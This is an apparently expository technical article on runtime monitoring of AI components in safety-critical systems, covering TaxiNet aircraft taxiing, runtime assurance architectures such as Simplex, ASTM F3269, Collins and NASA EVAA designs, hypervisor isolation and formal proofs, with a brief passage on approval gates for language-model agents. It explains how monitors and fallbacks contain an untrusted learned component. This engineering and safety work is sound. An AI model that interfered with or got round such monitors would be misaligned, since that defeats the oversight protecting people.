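# Monitoring an AI Component Inside a Safety-Critical System: Its Inputs, Its Outputs and the Behaviour of the Whole

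## Why an AI component needs monitoring, and the three places to watch it

A safety-critical system, such as an airliner, a railway signalling system or a nuclear reactor, is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Engineers now build AI components into some of these systems. An AI component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules, and it is most often a neural network that interprets camera images. Current methods cannot prove such a component correct to the standard that aviation demands. Engineers therefore add monitors, which are separate functions that check a condition while the system runs and raise an alarm when the condition fails, so that a simpler fallback function can take over.

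The terms used here come from safety engineering and are older than machine learning. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. A failure occurs when a part stops doing what its specification requires, such as when a camera stops working. Redundancy means having a second way to perform a function, so that one failure does not disable it. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, gives the example of using radar and lidar (ranging by laser) alongside ordinary cameras. An integrity level is a grade in a safety standard that determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a function. On the common scale from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the report's examples are traffic lights at the lowest level and electronic flight controls at the highest. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions,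 such as light, weather and speed, in which designers intend a system or component to work.

Engineers call a system safe when its risk, a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, falls below a level that society tolerates. A system can also be hazardous without failing. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers systems that work as intended but encounter situations they cannot handle, a description that fits AI components closely.

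### Steering along a runway by camera

Much of the research uses one test case, an experimental Boeing system called TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft along a runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the system. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline). A conventional, hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The hazard is that the aircraft leaves the runway, and Boeing required it to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

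*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the motion of a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s in a simple form:

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\varphi \qquad \varphi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

Here *p* is the cross-track position, *θ* the heading error, *v* the speed, Δ*t* the time step, *L* the distance between the front and rear wheels and *φ* the steering angle. The hats mark the network's estimates, which are all that the controller receives. Suppose that the estimate of *p* is always 2 m too high. The aircraft settles on a straight course when the estimate reaches zero, which happens when *p* is actually −2 m. Although the controller is working correctly, it will hold the aircraft there, outside Boeing's limit, for the length of the runway.

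In 2025 Boeing tested automated taxiing with a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California, with pilots on board to supervise. Boeing (2025) attributes more than 10% of commercial-aeroplane fatalities to ground operations. Warwick reported in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the experimental systems used machine learning, and that the tests were part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on requirements for safety-related AI.

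### Why proof of correctness fails

Aviation has an established way of showing that conventional software does what it should and nothing else. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers write requirements, derive tests from them and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, points out that nothing in the source code of a learned component traces back to a requirement. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and almost any image exercises nearly all of it. The component's behaviour depends on the numbers that training produced, more than two million of them in the version that *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes.

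A collection of training examples takes the place of the written requirement. The National Academies committee calls this specification permanently incomplete, since no one can collect data for every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that an image between two training images should produce an answer between their two answers. Training does not guarantee this, or that the answer depends on the feature the designers had in mind. The committee cites a network for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

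No one can test every possible input. The larger TaxiNet network takes images of 360 by 200 pixels in three colour channels, or 216,000 numbers per image. If each number can have 256 values, there are about 10^520,000 possible images. The network in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) takes images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but with 256 brightness levels there are still about 10^308 of them, compared with some 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera would record, but the images a camera could record are still far too many to test, and no one knows how to write a rule that separates them from the noise.

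For some networks, formal methods can prove that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the answer. Such a proof would not cover a shadow falling across the runway, which is not a small change. The committee considers the changes that these methods cover highly restrictive, and the methods do not scale to large, deep networks. The 8-by-16 network has just 32 units in its hidden layers, partly to make verification quicker.

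An AI component can also make errors when nothing is broken. Fremont and colleagues ran TaxiNet more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. When they repeated the failed runs using the true position instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the estimates alone caused the failures, even though nothing had broken down. The errors had ordinary triggers: dim light in the early morning, a crossing runway that hid the markings, and the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the picture shortly after noon.

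Retraining on a wider range of images helped a lot. One retrained version left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, though it still handled the crossing badly. These percentages come from a deliberately hard search on an early prototype, with starting positions up to 8 m off the centreline and up to 30° askew. They are therefore a poor guide to accident rates in service, though the diagnosis is more likely to carry over.

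The network's output may not show that it is wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists over-confidence, where a network returns a wrong answer with a high confidence score, among the basic obstacles to assurance. In networks that sort images into classes, the score usually comes from a softmax, a formula that rescales the raw outputs so that they add up to one. The results look like probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that they match how often the network is right. The original version of TaxiNet returns two estimates and no confidence score.

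The National Academies committee, describing the field at the end of 2024, put the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, at 97.0%. It put the error rate commonly expected of a safety-critical system at 10⁻⁹, and concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because ImageNet scores single photographs, whereas a safety target applies to a whole system, in which one bad estimate need not endanger anyone. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann tested two networks with visible errors and found that the aircraft tracked the centreline satisfactorily with either, because the controller was robust enough to tolerate the errors. Even so, a 3% error rate is thirty million times higher than 10⁻⁹. It would also be hard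 to show that a network had reached the lower rate. Demonstrating an error rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence takes about three billion independent trials without an error, or ninety-five years at one image per second.

The committee wants researchers to redesign AI components so that they keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain, but it accepts that such components will never be perfect and that system designers must plan for their errors. Its most relevant finding for monitoring is that an AI component is valid only if its training data varied in every way that will matter in service, an assumption nobody can check before deployment. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, therefore proposes keeping the assurance obtained at design time and calculating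 during operation how much confidence its assumptions still deserve.

### Before the network, after it and around the aircraft

In the runway system, the first place to watch is the stream of images, to check that each is of a kind the network can handle. Working on a NASA version of the system, He and Schumann check the image's brightness, its fuzziness and whether something blocks part of it. They also restrict operation to between 9:00 and 14:30, because the designers had trained the network on images taken at 9:00 and it stopped working once the afternoon shadow appeared.

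A check on the camera image can catch dirt on the lens before the aircraft starts to drift, provided that it detects that the image is abnormal, which is itself a difficult problem. He and Schumann found that a speck does little harm in most parts of the picture and serious harm in a few. With a speck on the lens, the network may still produce smooth, believable estimates and the aircraft may still be close to the centreline, so a check on the estimates or on the aircraft's position would show nothing wrong yet.

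A monitor on the output checks whether the estimate is plausible. This matters because the network can err even on a clear, familiar image. For example, one estimate might put the aircraft 1 m to the left of the centreline and the next, a second later, 7 m to the right. At 5 m/s the aircraft cannot have moved 8 m in a second, so at least one estimate is wrong. A monitor on the input would have no reason to flag the image, and a monitor on the aircraft's behaviour could not detect the error yet because the aircraft has not had time to respond. He and Schumann have one rule against such jumps and another against estimates that stay frozen, since the estimates should change as the aircraft rolls.

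Other faults degrade neither the images nor the estimates. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which analyses taxiing on a wet runway at dusk, lists a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the centreline as one cause of a runway departure. The network may then correctly report that the aircraft is 8 m off the line, so checking whether the estimate is plausible would not reveal the fault. Detecting it requires a monitor on the whole system that checks whether the aircraft is still where it can stop safely. One of He and Schumann's rules of this kind forbids an aircraft near the right-hand edge from pointing further right for more than ten seconds.

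A whole-system monitor can miss the network's errors if it relies on the network's own estimates. The rule about the edge does this, so the steady 2 m bias described earlier would shift the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's position by the same 2 m. Cofer's demonstration avoids this by working out the position separately from GPS, inertial sensors and conventional software that detects the centreline in the image. Even with good information, a whole-system monitor reacts only once the aircraft has strayed far enough to trigger it. By then there is less room to stop, which is the main reason to monitor the images and estimates as well.

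### Monitors inside and outside the AI component

Ferreira and colleagues also distinguish monitors by whether they belong to the AI component. An internal monitor is part of the network, which engineers train to return a measure of uncertainty with each answer or to decline to answer. An external monitor is a separate component. It counts as external even if it reads the values in the network's hidden layers, because engineers can build and change it without altering the network.

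The internal approach is appealing because, as Ferreira and colleagues grant, a clear account of the model's uncertainty is in theory all that a monitor needs. In practice, methods that provably deliver one take too long to run on a moving machine, and the approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough. The model's answer and its uncertainty estimate also come from the same training data and largely from the same numbers, so one gap in the data can make both unreliable, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. Because an internal monitor is itself learned, every obstacle to proving the network correct applies to the monitor too.

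An external monitor can be ordinary software, and ASTM F3269, a standard for keeping unproven flight functions within safe bounds, relies on this. He and Schumann explain that the monitor is a traditional program that engineers certify separately, and that its assessment of the AI component is always available. The safety argument can then rest on parts that engineers know how to verify. Cofer's demonstration reflects the same preference. It uses separate position estimates to decide when to slow or halt the aircraft, and gives a monitor of the network's confidence the lesser job of helping the aircraft resume after a temporary intervention.

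A monitor that looks only at the images is independent of the network, but it can miss that network's weak spots because, as Ferreira and colleagues note, two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. Cofer questioned more generally whether engineers can always devise a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the learned component. On a runway they probably can, because GPS supplies a position without any learning. A car that must brake hard for a pedestrian but only ease off for a moving vehicle has no comparable second source. A laser can detect an object ahead but not identify it, and a car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. Ferreira and colleagues argue that in such cases engineers have to monitor the learned function itself.

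## How a monitored architecture is designed

### From a hazard to a condition a computer can check

To design a monitor, engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and work down to a comparison between quantities the system can measure. Ferreira and colleagues recount how Machin and colleagues did this for a mobile industrial robot. Machin's group used a form of HAZOP, a hazard analysis in which engineers ask what would happen if each step of a system's intended behaviour came too late, too fast, in the wrong direction or not at all. The analysis produces objectives in ordinary language, such as that the robot must not collide with a human. Engineers then turn this objective into a comparison the monitor can compute, between the robot's braking distance and the distance to any obstacle its laser detects.

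In symbols, the robot may keep moving only while

$$d > v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *d* is the measured distance, *v* the robot's speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. Take a robot moving at 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 1 m/s². It needs 0.7 m to stop. That figure assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.8 m in the 1.2 s before it stops, so the threshold has to be 2.5 m.

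The monitor does not need to recognise people, because the laser detects both people and crates, and treating every obstacle as a person causes only some needless stops. The previous section explained why a car cannot treat every obstacle alike, and nobody can write a rule that identifies a pedestrian from raw pixel values. Ferreira and colleagues therefore express the requirement in terms of the learned detector's input, internal values or output.

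A monitor can use a laser to measure whether an obstacle is more than 2.5 m away, but it cannot verify during the drive that the detector has not missed a pedestrian, because that would take a second and better detector. It has to rely on indirect signs of an error, such as an unusual image or two outputs that contradict each other, and the link between these signs and the hazard is uncertain.

Engineers can make the task smaller by working out which errors matter. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study of a self-driving car in which Dreossi and colleagues found that the errors of a learned obstacle detector threatened safety only at certain combinations of speed and distance to other vehicles. On the runway, an error of 1 m in the estimated position matters much more when the aircraft is near its limit and pointing outwards than when it is rolling slowly along the centreline. A monitor could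 therefore be stricter in the first situation. Ferreira and colleagues consider this approach promising and say that nobody had yet explored it for monitoring learned components.

The hazard analysis also has to look beyond broken parts, because an AI component can cause harm while working as built. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) identified the safety constraints on a neural-network autopilot flying in formation, using a method that treats accidents as failures of control. A runtime assurance system around the autopilot avoids collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates.

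To turn a condition such as the robot's into a complete requirement, engineers also need to write down its assumptions, its threshold, which signal it uses and how often that signal arrives, what must happen and by when, and who or what has the authority to act and to restart the system. The entries for the robot and for an aircraft that taxis using a camera might read as follows, with illustrative figures.

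| | Mobile robot | Taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | People walk at 1.5 m/s or less; the brakes deliver 1 m/s² | The surface allows braking at 1 m/s²; the position error stays below 0.5 m |
| Signal and update rate | Laser distance and wheel speed, 20 times a second | GPS position, heading and speed, 10 times a second |
| Threshold | Obstacle within 2.5 m at a speed of 1 m/s | Predicted stopping point more than 5 m from the centreline |
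| Response and deadline | Full braking within 0.2 s | Full braking within 0.5 s |
| Authority | The monitor stops the robot; a supervisor restarts it | The monitor stops the aircraft; the pilot decides whether to continue |

Leaving an entry blank creates a gap that testing may not reveal. For example, a wet floor lengthens the robot's braking distance even though the laser and the comparison still work correctly. Nobody has a reason to check the floor if the assumption about the brakes was never recorded.

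### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The architecture that carries such conditions is older than the current interest in neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to 1998 work by Seto and colleagues, who proposed the name Simplex, and to Lui Sha's article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Control engineers wanted to try out new controllers on running equipment without risking it. Sha's answer was to use a high-performance controller most of the time and have a simple, well-understood one take over when the system approaches a state from which the simple one could no longer recover it. Sha also saw an economic use for this arrangement in industries such as semiconductor manufacturing, where operators could benefit from a better controller without fully trusting it.

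Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called this idea runtime assurance in 2013, and Schierman and colleagues extended it in 2015 to several fallback functions and several levels of an aircraft's control. ASTM International, a standards body, published the first edition of F3269 in 2017. That edition covered software whose behaviour is hard to predict and defined the monitor as a function that watches the aircraft's state.

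The second edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) is broader than the first. The primary function, which the standard calls the complex function, can now be any hardware or software not developed to accepted aviation practice. A monitor may watch that function directly, watch its effect on the system, or do both. ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft but says that parts of it may suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. The standard also allows a person to serve as either the primary or the fallback function.

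### The parts in order

Data first reaches the **input manager**, which accepts both trustworthy and untrustworthy data, checks them and passes on only what the other safety functions may rely on. One check, which ASTM calls dynamic consistency, compares independent measurements using a known model of how the system moves. For example, if an aircraft's wheel speed is measured at 5 m/s but its GPS position jumps by 40 m in a second, at least one measurement is wrong, and the input manager can withhold the position before a monitor uses it.

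The **primary function** receives its own inputs and performs the task. Designers have some freedom to decide where it begins and ends. In the runway example, they could treat the neural network alone as the primary function and monitor its position estimates, or include the steering controller and monitor the steering commands. In F3269, the monitored part sits within a "larger system", which may be a whole aircraft or only its propulsion. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the applicant and the certification authority settle the boundary together.

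The **monitors** check the conditions identified in the hazard analysis. F3269 distinguishes the predefined bounds from the trigger threshold. The predefined bounds are the limits within which the larger system stays safe, and crossing one counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system. The trigger threshold is set inside those bounds, far enough from them to allow for delays and for the time the fallback function needs. For the taxiing aircraft, the bound might be the runway edge and the threshold a line several metres closer to the centre.

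The **switch** connects exactly one source of commands to the system. When several monitors raise alarms together, F3269 has the monitoring function choose the response, so the switch receives a single unambiguous instruction and can be very simple. Designers also have to decide when control returns to the primary function. If it returns as soon as the condition holds again, control may switch back and forth near the threshold, which engineers call chattering. Designers usually prevent this by requiring the system to move well inside the threshold before control returns.

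The **fallback function** brings the system to a safe state or keeps it there. It may perform worse than the primary function, but it has to work safely everywhere the primary function operates. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a drastic fallback in a German cargo-drone design, which ends the flight if the drone crosses its geofence. This is acceptable because the drone flies over unpopulated land. In a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) example of a machine-learning autopilot for a small aeroplane, the first fallback is automatic and the second is the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke.

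For every point in the intended operating range, such as each combination of speed and visibility, the designers must show that some monitor can detect misbehaviour and that some fallback function can then keep the system safe. Where either is missing, they must add it or prohibit operation there. For example, if the only usable position monitor on a taxiway needs GPS, the aircraft may not use its neural network on stretches where buildings block the signal. ASTM calls the range protected in this way "RTA system coverage". This is different from a monitor's coverage in the sense of the share of dangerous errors it detects in time.

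### What engineers verify, and what they can leave unverified

In runtime assurance, engineers must verify the input manager, the monitors, the switch and the fallback function. Nagarajan and colleagues, describing the draft of the 2021 edition, explain that these parts need the assurance level that the primary function would otherwise need for its task. If an error in steering the aircraft could be catastrophic, that is level A, the highest in aviation.

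The primary function can go unverified because the safety argument does not depend on its output being correct. If the neural network's output takes the aircraft past the threshold, the monitor detects this and the fallback function takes over from a position where it is known to work. This argument holds only if the monitor and fallback are correct, the threshold leaves the fallback enough room to act, and the primary function cannot interfere with the components that protect against its errors. The committee revising F3269 was still debating the last condition when Nagarajan and colleagues wrote. In the draft diagram, the primary function's output went straight to the monitor and the switch, and the committee considered sending it through the input manager first so that malformed data could not corrupt them.

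The 2017 edition told manufacturers to test even an unverified primary function until it performed as they intended, and to treat repeated takeovers during one mission as a sign that it did not. It also asked them to keep false alarms low, since these undermine users' confidence and disrupt operations. Nagarajan and colleagues cite Hook and colleagues, who argued in work on autopilots for small aeroplanes that developers should get partial credit for whatever assurance of the primary function they have already done.

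The arrangement is commercially attractive because developers can change the primary function after certification without certifying the aircraft again. This matters for a component such as TaxiNet, which improved greatly with retraining. Developers can avoid recertification only if the new version stays within the assumptions behind the monitors. A retrained network that allows the aircraft to taxi at twice the speed would need new thresholds and new evidence to support them.

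### Observing, rejecting, modifying, switching

Monitors differ in how much control they have over the system. The weakest only record an event or warn a person, while the machine keeps running. This suits early trials, because a false alarm does no harm, but it protects people only if someone responds in time. In NASA drone tests (Ancel et al., 2024), the assurance functions ran independently of the unassured autopilot, and either the software or the pilot could carry out a contingency action.

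A monitor can also reject an output, such as a position estimate that has jumped further than the aircraft could have moved. The controller then needs a substitute, such as the last good estimate updated from speed and heading. This substitute works only briefly, because an aircraft moving at 5 m/s with a 2° heading error drifts sideways by about 0.17 m every second and reaches a third of Boeing's 1.5 m limit in three seconds.

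Modifying a command leaves the primary function in control but restricts what it can do, for instance by capping the speed or steering angle. This intervention is gentle and can happen often without stopping the operation. Its weakness is that the primary function still chooses the command. If it steers the aircraft towards the runway edge, a cap on the steering angle will slow the turn but won't prevent the aircraft from reaching the edge.

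Switching controllers, as Simplex does, removes the primary function from the control loop. It is the only one of these interventions that still works when every output is wrong, but it is also the most disruptive when the alarm is false. On a runway, a false alarm can also create a new danger, since an aircraft that stops without reason may be in the path of another. Designs therefore often combine interventions, starting with a mild restriction and switching only if that is not enough.

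The difference between observing and intervening is easy to see in software agents built on language models, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. A program that records the commands for someone to read later is observing, while one that holds back a command to delete files until a person approves it is intervening. Refusing a command is often a sufficient fallback for these agents because a computer that does nothing, unlike a moving aircraft, usually stays as it was.

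### Collins Aerospace: several ways to find the centreline

The Collins Aerospace design that Cofer presented in 2020 applies this architecture to camera-based steering along runways and taxiways. Its safety requirements can conflict, because the aircraft must stay on the pavement but should not stop on the runway unnecessarily. A selector continually chooses the most trustworthy of three position monitors, which work without the network.

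The preferred monitor calculates position by adding up the velocity that GPS reports. A small, constant velocity error makes the position error grow in proportion to time, so an error of 0.05 m/s becomes 1 m after twenty seconds. The second monitor corrects this drift by finding the painted line in the image with conventional edge and pattern detection and resetting the GPS-based position. It also takes over when GPS is missing or has the larger error. When neither is available, an inertial monitor can bridge a short gap, but not guide a long taxi, by starting from the last good position and adding up measured accelerations twice. Its position error grows with the square of time, so an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces an error of 0.5 m after ten seconds and 1.5 m after about seventeen.

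A separate function, the contingency manager, then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. It bases the command on where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest. An aircraft that is moving at 5 m/s, points 10° away from the centreline and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop and moves 2.2 m sideways in doing so. At half the speed, it needs 3.1 m and moves 0.5 m sideways. Slowing down therefore restores much of the safety margin without halting the aircraft. It also gives the network time to produce a better estimate and the monitors time to reach a more certain result. Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the code satisfies them.

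To test the design, the team used badly trained networks. One had seen only morning images and had to steer at 16:00. Another had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs, the false alarm rate or measured distances from the centreline, so the tests support the claim that the architecture can contain a defective network but are weak evidence of how reliably it does so. The defect also favours the design, because unfamiliar light affects the network but not GPS. Fog would be harder, because it could blind both the network and the vision monitor, leaving only GPS and a short period of inertial estimates.

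Collins later used the same principle in the air. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system for avoiding other aircraft in which a neural network and a conventional planner each propose an avoidance route. The runtime assurance software predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether each route keeps them far enough apart, and selects one. Here the monitor can check a route before the aircraft follows it, which was not possible with position estimates on the runway. The demonstrations included different encounter geometries, a moving weather cell and an intentionally defective network, again without published failure rates. Cofer also reports a formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis confirmed that the network turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but found that at the minimum distance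 the network did not turn away from an approaching one.

### EVAA: several simple monitors in place of one

NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) grew out of an automatic ground-collision avoidance system based on research that began in the 1980s. The system predicts an aircraft's path over the terrain and takes over when the aircraft must turn or climb to avoid the ground. Hook and Skoog report in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that the US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16 fighters in 2014 and that it had been credited with saving nine lives. In that system, the function that the monitor overrides is, in effect, a human pilot. The FAA took an interest in the extension of this work to unmanned aircraft, and ASTM set up the working group that produced the 2017 standard.

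A drone flying by itself must avoid the ground, other aircraft and obstacles, stay inside its permitted area, and find somewhere to come down if the engine fails. Hook and Skoog argue for dividing this work along the lines of a pilot's tasks, with a separate monitor for each, instead of building one "mother of all" monitors. Each monitor is small enough for engineers to verify, and a set of simple systems is more robust than one complicated system. Engineers can also change the geofence without affecting the terrain monitor.

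Because the monitors are separate, the terrain monitor may request a climb just as the traffic monitor requests a descent. In EVAA, each monitor reports both the manoeuvre it requests and the consequence of not making it, and a component called the "moral compass" selects the request whose refusal would have the gravest consequence. It follows written rules about when safety takes priority over the mission and when protecting people takes priority over saving the aircraft. For example, a drone that had to choose between leaving its permitted area and hitting an occupied building would leave the area.

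This ranking is sensible, but the monitors can still conflict, because obeying the most urgent one may violate another's condition. The 2017 edition of F3269 lists the aircraft's state and the time each recovery takes as factors for designers to consider alongside consequence. The 2021 edition requires a clear priority logic but leaves its content to the designer. Nagarajan and colleagues identify the choice among several monitors and fallbacks as a subject for further research.

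EVAA also replaces the input manager in the 2017 diagram with an integrity manager, which adds health checks on the system itself. It adds a second switch for when the equipment is degraded, so that the safety monitors can continue to work during an emergency. It splits the fallback function between a monitor, which requests a manoeuvre, and a coupler, which translates the request into commands for the aircraft's existing autopilot. This avoids writing a new flight controller for each aircraft but makes every recovery depend on that autopilot. Hook and Skoog describe an installation on a drone weighing up to 115 pounds at take-off but report no results showing how often the selection was right.

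### Separating AI from safety functions on one computer

All these designs assume that the primary function cannot disturb its monitor. This is easy to ensure when the two run on separate computers, but harder when they share one, as they often must in small vehicles to save weight and power. Neural networks usually run under large operating systems such as Linux, with software that is fast on average but has unpredictable timing and is exposed to attack. A monitor on the same machine could miss its deadline because the network is using the processor or memory.

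In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) use a hypervisor to divide one computer into two sides. A hypervisor is a thin layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and lets several operating systems share it without access to each other's resources. The neural network runs on one side under ordinary Linux. The monitor and the fallback controller run on the other, which is the only side that controls the motors. The two sides exchange data only through fixed channels. If the network's side crashes or an attacker takes it over, the monitor's side can take control because it has its own processor cores and memory.

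The first test used a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright on a rotating arm. The pendulum falls quickly, so timing is critical. A small neural network normally balances it. Every 2 ms the monitor calculates an index of instability from the angles and their rates of change. While the index is below 1, the fallback controller can still recover the pendulum, and at 1 the monitor switches to that controller. It returns control to the network only once the index has fallen to 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. The monitor also checks that fresh commands are arriving and treats a late one from the network as a fault. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback controller brought it back, and the network resumed control.

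The control loop has 4 ms for each cycle. The longest of 10,000 measured cycles, including the neural network and the communication between the two sides, took 3.976 ms. That leaves a margin of only 0.6%, and a cycle could take longer than any of those measured. The monitor protects against the occasional late answer, but a slightly larger network would presumably trigger it far more often.

The second test used a wheeled rover that drives down a corridor. Its monitor uses laser distance measurements to define zones around the rover. When an obstacle enters the outer zone, the monitor modifies the network's command to limit the speed to 1.5 m/s, and in the middle zone it lowers the limit to 1 m/s. If an obstacle enters the inner zone, the rover stops, and an operator must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. The researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover,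 and the monitor commanded a stop within its 100 ms cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, but the monitor limited its speed in the bends and for part of the straight, and it finished the course without a collision.

Two features of the rover weaken the claim that its network can be entirely untrustworthy. Nesti and colleagues made the zones at the sides small, since wider ones would have caused constant false stops in a corridor only 2 m wide. They justified this partly by the network's output limit of 1 m/s. The safety argument for the side walls therefore relies on a limit in the primary function, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The network also steers by the same laser distances that the monitor uses, so a faulty laser could give both wrong distances. A hypervisor keeps software faults apart, but it does not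 protect against a fault in a shared sensor or a power failure on the shared board. Nesti and colleagues also stress the added complexity, because they had to assign every device to one side or the other and needed several attempts to divide the rover's hardware.

### What a proof of Simplex establishes

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the pendulum design. Its monitor checks the present state, but a sufficiently bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. To guarantee recovery, the monitor would have to predict the state one step ahead. They left this prediction out to save computing time, and because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments.

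A proof has to close that gap. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, model Simplex as a program that mixes switching logic with continuous motion and verify it in PVS, a tool that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They write the architecture as

$$\big((?M;\; m_{\tau,M}(\alpha)) \;\cup\; (?\neg M;\; \beta)\big)^{*}$$

Here *α* is the primary function, *β* the fallback function and *M* the condition that the monitor checks. The expression $m_{\tau,M}(\alpha)$ means that the primary function runs with a check of *M* at least every *τ* seconds. The formula reads: if *M* holds, run the primary function under the monitor; if it does not, run the fallback function; repeat any number of times. Slagel and colleagues prove that a safety property *S* always holds, provided that a designer can find a handover condition *G* for which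 three statements are true:

1. At the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*.
2. From any safe state, the primary function under the monitor keeps *S* true, and whenever *M* has failed, *G* holds.
3. From any state in which *G* holds, the fallback function keeps *S* true however often it runs.

For the taxiing aircraft, *S* could be that the aircraft is on the runway, and *G* that braking now would stop it before the edge. *M* would then be a stricter version of *G* that leaves enough room for the worst possible steering in the *τ* seconds between checks.

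The result is general, so a designer needs to prove only the three statements for a particular system. The primary function can remain a black box, but the second statement still requires some limit on what it can do between checks. In one of the NASA examples, software of unknown behaviour flies an aircraft inside a circular area surrounded by a warning ring. The proof assumes maximum speeds $V_x$ and $V_y$ in the two horizontal directions. Before the monitor notices that the aircraft has left the inner area, it can travel at most

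$$d_\tau = \tau\sqrt{V_x^2 + V_y^2}$$

and the fallback function then needs up to two turning radii to bring it round. With both speeds at 10 m/s, a check every half second and a turning radius of 40 m, the ring has to be about 87 m wide. The limit on speed needs a justification that does not depend on the unverified software, such as the power of the engine.

Proof can also reveal requirements that designers have overlooked. In another example, a drone follows a second one at a safe distance and brakes to a minimum speed if it gets too close. Slagel and colleagues could complete the proof only after they limited the interval between checks to at most the time the drone needs to brake from its maximum to its minimum speed. They also verified a version in which the primary function regains control. They proved that every run of this version is safe, but only that at least one run recovers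 the monitored condition.

The proof covers a model in which the monitor evaluates *M* on the true state of the system and the fallback function moves the aircraft exactly as its equations prescribe. The airspace example ignores height, and the following drone always brakes at its full rate. A wet runway breaks the assumption about braking, and a GPS error of 2 m makes the monitor check *M* for the wrong position. Slagel and colleagues do not address the difficulties of industrial deployment, so designers still have to show by other means that the sensors are accurate enough, that the compiled code matches the model, and that the fallback performs as well on the actual aircraft as in the equations.

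## Monitoring what goes into the AI component

A monitor on the input can raise an alarm before the AI component has produced an estimate. Engineers usually build it in three layers, which check that the sensor is working, then that conditions are inside the ODD, and then that the input resembles the training data (the OOD check). Running the checks from easiest to hardest avoids wasted work, since there is little point in comparing a corrupted image with the training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar series for a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing, with the ODD and OOD checks before the network and a check on the network's own behaviour after it.

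### Sensor health

Missing data are the easiest fault to detect. A camera that takes ten images a second should deliver one every 100 ms, so a timer can raise an alarm when 300 ms pass without a new image. To detect damage in transmission, the camera can send a checksum, a short number calculated from all the pixel values. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and discards the image if the two numbers differ.

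A frozen camera, which delivers the same image repeatedly, is more dangerous because the image may show a well-lit, familiar runway that both later layers would accept. Electronic noise makes successive images from a working camera differ slightly even when the aircraft is parked, so a monitor can raise an alarm when several raw images in a row are identical.

Other faults damage only part of the picture, such as the stuck pixels, shifted pixels and random noise that Ferreira and colleagues list. Ordinary image processing can detect many of these by comparing the noise and lighting in each image with those of normal images. Researchers have also used it to find water droplets in images from self-driving cars. After detecting a fault, the system can adjust the camera's settings or switch to a backup.

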